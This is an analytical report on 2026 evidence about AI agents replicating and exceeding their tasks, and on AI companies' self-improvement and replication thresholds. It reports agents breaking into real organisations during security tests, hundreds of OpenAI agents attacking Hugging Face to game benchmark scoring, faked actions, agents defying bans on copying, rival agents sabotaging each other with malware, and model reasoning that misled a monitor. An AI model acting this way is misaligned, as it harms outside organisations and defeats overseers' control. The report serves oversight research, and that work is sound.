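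A company could test this directly by giving agents sole charge of one part of development, such as the training data for a particular skill, through a whole model generation. A second group would do the same job using the same chips, but people would choose the experiments. If the agents alone achieved a tenth as much, people would still be essential to that work, whatever the overall speed-up. If they achieved nine-tenths as much, the company could then let the resulting model run the next round and see whether it did better than its predecessor.

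## Whether agents copy themselves or take resources without being told to

In the laboratory experiments on replication, people told the agents to copy themselves. In two other experiments and a series of incidents in 2026, nobody had told them to. In one of these experiments, many models started more copies than their job needed. In the incidents, agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and some tried to get money or used other people's computers.

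### Copies beyond what the job needed

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, assigned 21 models to keep an online service running. Each agent ran on a cluster of servers and had permission to start and stop copies of programs there. The researchers never mentioned copying in the instructions. They gave each model two tasks, with ten trials of each.

- **Rising load.** Requests pile up, and the agent has to bring its service back to a healthy state. Three running copies are enough.
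- **Shrinking service.** An automatic process keeps removing copies to save resources, and the agent has to keep the service available.

The main measure is the overuse rate:

overuse rate = trials in which the agent made more copies than the job required ÷ all trials

| Model | Overuse, rising load | Overuse, shrinking service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
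| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That depends on how often a model must use too many copies to count as having the tendency. In each job, 11 of the 21 did so in at least two trials out of ten, but only 7 under rising load and 8 in the shrinking service did so in at least half. Three models appear twice, with reasoning switched on and off, so the 21 entries cover 18 models.

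The reversals in the table suggest that overuse depends more on the job than on any fixed trait of the model. Adding copies is the normal way to fix an overloaded service, and nobody had told the agents that three would be enough. In one trial, a Qwen agent added a copy, saw that the load still looked unhealthy, and considered whether the new copy wasn't ready yet or the reading was out of date. An agent that skips this check may add several more copies at once, which is careless engineering rather than an attempt to spread.

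The copies also stayed on the operator's cluster, where the operator could delete them. With open-weight models, each new copy included the weights, but the cluster's software did the copying after a short command. With closed models, the copy included only the scaffold.

For the shrinking service, the researchers counted the job as done only if the agent set up a separate service that the automatic process would not remove. An agent that "escaped" in this way was doing what the job required. Although this scenario sounds more like a test of self-preservation, the result mainly shows what agents will do when told to keep something running.

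A smaller follow-up with four models is better evidence of unwanted copying. The researchers repeated the rising-load job but forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, and o4-mini copied in two trials instead of nine. Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, still copied in nine trials out of ten, and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. The paper's text describes the Claude models as complying perfectly, but its table of results contradicts this for Sonnet 4. The agents that copied themselves disobeyed the ban, although it left them no obvious way to finish the job.

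The researchers then warned the agents that any that failed would be shut down and replaced. With the warning, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and made too many copies in two trials instead of none. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that self-preservation can override a rule. But a change of one or two trials could easily be due to chance, and none of the other three models copied themselves more often after the warning.

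### Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

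In the tests, which involved three models, Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did this in four runs, and in all four it carried on after recognising that the company's systems were real.
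- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. It also tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an account, but failed.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Mythos 5's search for money is the clearest attempt in these cases to acquire resources, but the money was for one step of the exercise, not for the model's own computing. The research model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic restarted that run from various points, the model usually continued its attack.

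The July search had missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and subagent logs. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

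Using Claude as the reviewer is a weakness because one model's reasoning can mislead another. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The wider search found that incident but could have missed others with equally persuasive reasoning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a very different rate. When AISI tested Mythos 5 on a similar task, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

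| Search or test | Runs with such actions | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

The rates differ by a factor of millions because the totals count different things. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents in them probably had no chance to attack anyone. AISI deliberately connected its tests to the internet, switched off the model's cyber safeguards and asked for an attack on a simulated network. Its figure is the best guide to what Mythos 5 does when it has an opportunity and a reason to attack, although with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. None of the three rates applies to ordinary use, in which few people ask an agent to attack anything.

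Milder cases also occurred outside security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted or paid data, and getting around a limit on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

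### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident involved far more agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them on a security benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

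METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are like this. The agents took resources along the way, using login details they had found online, running programs on a cloud machine someone else had rented, and gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

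Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as self-preservation. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances, and some crashed their own runs while collecting information for the others. This behaviour also doesn't fit the idea that each agent was only trying to finish its own task. METR found that agents tended to help their "peers", and a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate whether that training caused the behaviour.

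The attack by 700 agents is also closer to one event with many participants than to 700 independent examples. Hundreds joined after one agent found a weakness and another confirmed it, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often a single agent would start such an attack.

Three people carried out METR's investigation over six days at OpenAI, which limited them mostly to events between 7 and 13 July. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked, though all the examples METR found were small tests.

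The agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR was not asked to examine this later activity. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR did not check OpenAI's claims.

### Rival agents and self-copying programs

Agents have also written programs that copy themselves. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents running the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. Only one version could be in use, and at first none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

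The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. Without being told to, they locked rivals out of their accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the rivals' work, and used self-replicating malware. But the malware was made up of small, ordinary programs, and Anthropic does not describe the agents copying any model's weights. Such malware can keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped, but it can't plan or adapt as an agent can.

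How the conflicts ended varied by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. The older models seldom considered what the other agents were trying to do, and Anthropic thinks this is why they kept escalating.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents took too much of a shared resource without any hostility. They had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they had no way to coordinate. Each agent made requests so often that in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Because copies of one model tend to act alike, a habit that would be harmless in one agent can overwhelm a system when many agents have it.

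### Why the agents did it

An incident report can prove that a kind of behaviour happens, which can be enough for a warning. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". Finding the cause is harder because an incident has no comparison group. The agents may have had goals of their own, pushed an assigned task too far, or reacted to a badly designed test.

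Anthropic at first mostly blamed the tests, because nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits and Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. A later result supports this explanation. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of its attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view, mainly because of Mythos 5. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When Mythos 5 had clearer evidence that the internet was real, it was more likely to mention possible harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus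 5 and Mythos 5.1. The OpenAI agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so confusion about the rules can't explain that case.

Most of the evidence therefore fits agents that carry a task too far, often in tests that gave them a reason to. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task. That finding is based partly on the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic admits it trusted too much in July, but also on reruns and measurements of activity inside the models.

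In all these incidents, the agents were still working on a task, which makes it harder to tell whether they had goals of their own. Researchers could test this by letting an agent finish an ordinary job, then leaving it running with access to its weights and a spare machine, and with no threat of shutdown. If it then copied itself, an unfinished task could not be the reason.

METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data to find out how often such behaviour occurs and what causes it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR had no such access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

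### Replication outside laboratories

Of these cases, only the open-weight models in Zhang and colleagues' study are reported to have copied their own weights, and they did so on a cluster that the researchers controlled. Anthropic stated in July that Claude had not copied itself out in the three incidents known at the time, and its summary of the fourth describes no such copying. METR's main findings include none either, but they don't cover the later break-in at OpenAI.

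This is weak evidence about what agents would do if they could reach their weights. Anthropic ran its security tests on computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so Claude had no opportunity to copy itself. It also had no reason to, because a copy of the weights would not have helped it find the hidden data.

None of these investigations confirmed a self-sustaining AI replicator outside a laboratory. The closest case, which Zhang and colleagues mention in passing, is a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies of a program to a user's cluster. The paper gives no evidence that the copies could have survived outside that cluster.

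The investigations were also not designed to find such a replicator. Anthropic searched records of its own models, and METR examined about a week of one incident. Neither would detect an open-weight model that a criminal had released onto hijacked servers. To confirm a case, investigators would need to find an agent that ran its own weights on machines outside its operator's control and kept replacing lost copies after people had stopped helping it. Hosting companies and security firms are more likely than AI developers to find one, because developers receive no records from a model running on someone else's computer.

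## Thresholds that companies and evaluators have set, and whether they have been met

Several AI companies have written down in advance which AI abilities would lead them to tighten security or stop development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up or automates AI research, and Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own. All three companies also once had a threshold for replication but dropped it.

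### The written thresholds

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets them set their own thresholds.

| Document | Threshold for self-improvement | What follows | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests, reports with outside review | No threshold |
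| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | *High*: AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. *Critical*: AI research is fully automated, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | *High*: stronger security. *Critical*: a halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | A topic for research, with no threshold |
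| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI has substantially sped up progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before wide use | No threshold |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Companies define their own risk levels | Companies must judge the risk acceptable before they go ahead | A possible source of loss of control |

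None of these documents names a test with a pass mark. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Some thresholds are also much higher than others. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is about the level Anthropic set as its threshold. OpenAI's critical level would require progress five times as fast as in 2024. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31%.

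A threshold can change what a company does. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August after the model crossed the critical level for cybersecurity. The pause cannot have been long, since OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra safety report in September.

### Anthropic's two routes

One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to do the work of its entire research and research engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thinks it is unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research. Anthropic thinks the model is not close to replacing its staff.

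The second route concerns the pace of progress, and has three conditions.

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate. It must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
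3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of 9 times as much compute. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

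### Whether the July models had already crossed it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached a doubling, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low.

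In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought that Anthropic had understated the private evidence by publicly describing the speed-up as less than two, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

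The judgement was close, and METR did not claim that Anthropic was wrong. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish a speed-up just under twofold from one just over.

The cause of the speed-up was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025, but believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. The rule requires only that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. METR's estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the increase by October easily meets that condition, and Tadepalli's estimate of less than half could meet it too.

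### The announcement in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Its statements changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
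| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | The company had met the threshold |

Anthropic based its 10 November statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen.

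Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the 9 November conclusion because METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 only days before. Mowshowitz noted elsewhere that Anthropic had already put the figure at 1.5 or more in its report on Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier.

Zinner argues that the two November statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. That is true, but it also shows that a report on a single model is a poor place to apply this rule, because a company can double its pace through many models and tools, none of which would cross a threshold alone.

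### How the choice of baseline decides the answer

METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's rule also requires a comparison with its fastest sustained rate, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a capability score rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI helped much, but by 14 points a year over the best three generations. If it now rises by 20 points a year, that is twice the average but only 1.4 times the fastest rate. To meet Anthropic's rule, it would have to rise by 28 points a year, twice the fastest rate.

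This matters because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025. Cotra, writing in her own name, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion holds only if the period METR used is a fair substitute for the fastest earlier one.

METR's figure of 1.9 could instead be too low. The baseline is supposed to exclude significant help from AI, but AI was already writing code in 2025. If AI had raised the earlier rate by 10%, removing its contribution would increase the figure to 2.1 and put Anthropic over the threshold.

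The result also depends on whose progress counts, since METR's figure for all developers together was only 1.4. METR's overall judgement covered well-specified tasks, whereas the rule refers to capabilities as a whole. If progress on work that is hard to grade has sped up less, the figure for capabilities as a whole would be lower.

Anthropic has changed the baseline before. Its March 2025 policy used the average rate from 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic estimated at a 35-fold gain in effective compute per year, so doubling the rate meant a gain of about 1,000-fold in a year. The 81-fold year in the current policy's example would have been only about 1.2 times the older baseline rate. That example is only illustrative, but it shows how much the meaning of "double" depends on which years a company uses as its baseline.

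### What "observe or expect" changes

An acceleration in research shows up in benchmark trends only after the faster work has taken place. If the true pace climbs steadily over a year from 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate, it passes twice the old rate after six months, but the average for the year so far does not reach that level until the end of the year. Researchers also need several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good release.

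Letting a company act on what it expects avoids this delay, which is a good reason for the rule to allow it. The measured pace is already near two, so almost any forecast of further acceleration would meet the first condition.

Outsiders have much less to check when the claim is a forecast. METR could examine the scores behind a claim about past progress, and other researchers could question its method, but a forecast depends on the company's plans and its judgement of unreleased models. The rule also sets no time limit. Anthropic could count a doubling it expects next month or one it expects in three years, and readers of the November statement cannot tell which it meant.

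Anthropic could fix much of this by publishing the capability score it expects by a set date, such as June 2027, along with the score that would follow from its baseline. Anyone could then check whether the expected acceleration had happened, and the company would reveal little about its methods.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Anthropic's plan at this threshold has five parts. It will

- fund ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers,
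- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including from its own staff and models,
- test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies,
- get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and
- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

The plan does not include a pause. The same policy recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, the policy says developers should make a strong case that their models have no dangerous goals and that even their chief executives could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

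GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, someone at the company expected people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise them.

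That defence is accurate, but it also supports the critics' main point, that a threshold restrains a company much less if the consequences of crossing it can be changed as the company nears it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026.

One commitment to delay remains. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The commitment probably does not apply now, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were both at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in November.

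The November statement also makes it unclear whether Anthropic's rule on outside review applies to any current model. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. But it declared the threshold met because of models it expects to have. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

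### What became of replication

Replication was one of the earliest thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate, defined as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. OpenAI's first framework, three months later, included replication in a category called model autonomy. In May 2024 Google DeepMind added a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

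In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold with a "checkpoint" for general autonomy, based on whether a model could do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. The July 2026 policy has four thresholds: two for biological and chemical weapons, one for sabotage by AI, and one for automated research.

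Google DeepMind's next framework, in February 2025, dropped the level for replication and added levels for models that might deceive people and undermine human control. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics. It reserved formal thresholds for risks that it considered plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It judged that the research topics did not yet meet these criteria. OpenAI also excluded from the replication topic cases that depend on abilities it already tracks, such as hacking.

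There is a reasonable case for these changes. Ordinary open-weight models had passed Fudan University's simple test by the end of 2024, so a threshold at that level could not identify the models that need expensive precautions. Tests of a model also cannot show how quickly defenders would remove its copies. A company with closed models can prevent the most direct form of replication by protecting the weights.

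But tracking hacking alone misses part of the problem. In Air and colleagues' experiments, newer releases of Claude did better because they had improved at installing the copy, and a hacking test would not have detected this.

The timing also looks poor in hindsight, because the companies dropped their thresholds in 2024 and 2025, before the first experiments in which agents broke into other machines and passed working copies of themselves from one machine to the next. OpenAI's judgement that the risk could not yet be measured is harder to defend now that several groups have measured large parts of it.

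### What outsiders can check

The self-improvement thresholds are among the hardest for outsiders to verify. Outsiders would need to know what a company's researchers do to judge whether AI could replace them. They would need scores for unreleased models to judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, and also records of staff, spending and experiments to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI.

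Companies have published more than they had to. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he says he came to value them because they disclosed alarming findings that the company could have kept to itself. Even so, Anthropic chooses the baseline, makes the forecast, decides whether it has met the threshold and controls what reviewers may publish. The EU code goes a little further by requiring signatories to show their reasoning to a regulator, but the public sees at most a summary.

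Replication would be much easier to check, because anyone with suitable computers can test an open-weight model, and outside researchers have already tested closed models through ordinary public access. The companies have therefore dropped the threshold that outsiders could best test and kept the ones that depend most on the companies' own judgement.

### Abilities that no threshold covers

The existing thresholds don't cover several abilities shown in the experiments. For example, an open-weight model's ability to copy itself across a network meets none of them, unless its hacking skill alone is high enough to meet one. The frameworks also bind only the companies that wrote them. The models that replicated themselves in Air and colleagues' experiments were versions of Qwen, which none of these three companies makes.

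An agent that rewrites its scaffold, meaning its tools and instructions, can gain abilities after its developer has finished testing the model. Developers can try several scaffolds during testing, but nobody has set a threshold for how much an agent may improve itself after release, or for how long it may run before someone retests it.

The thresholds also cover partial automation of research poorly. Athanor's agents matched the official release of a small model, which is impressive but far from replacing a company's whole research staff. Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, which a model would meet if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Its current policy has no such threshold, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones.

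Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers some of what happened in the incidents of 2026, since it applies to AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to deceive. But the sabotage must also be irreversible and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company to find out how a test is scored would probably not meet those conditions, even if they did so for days without anyone's permission.
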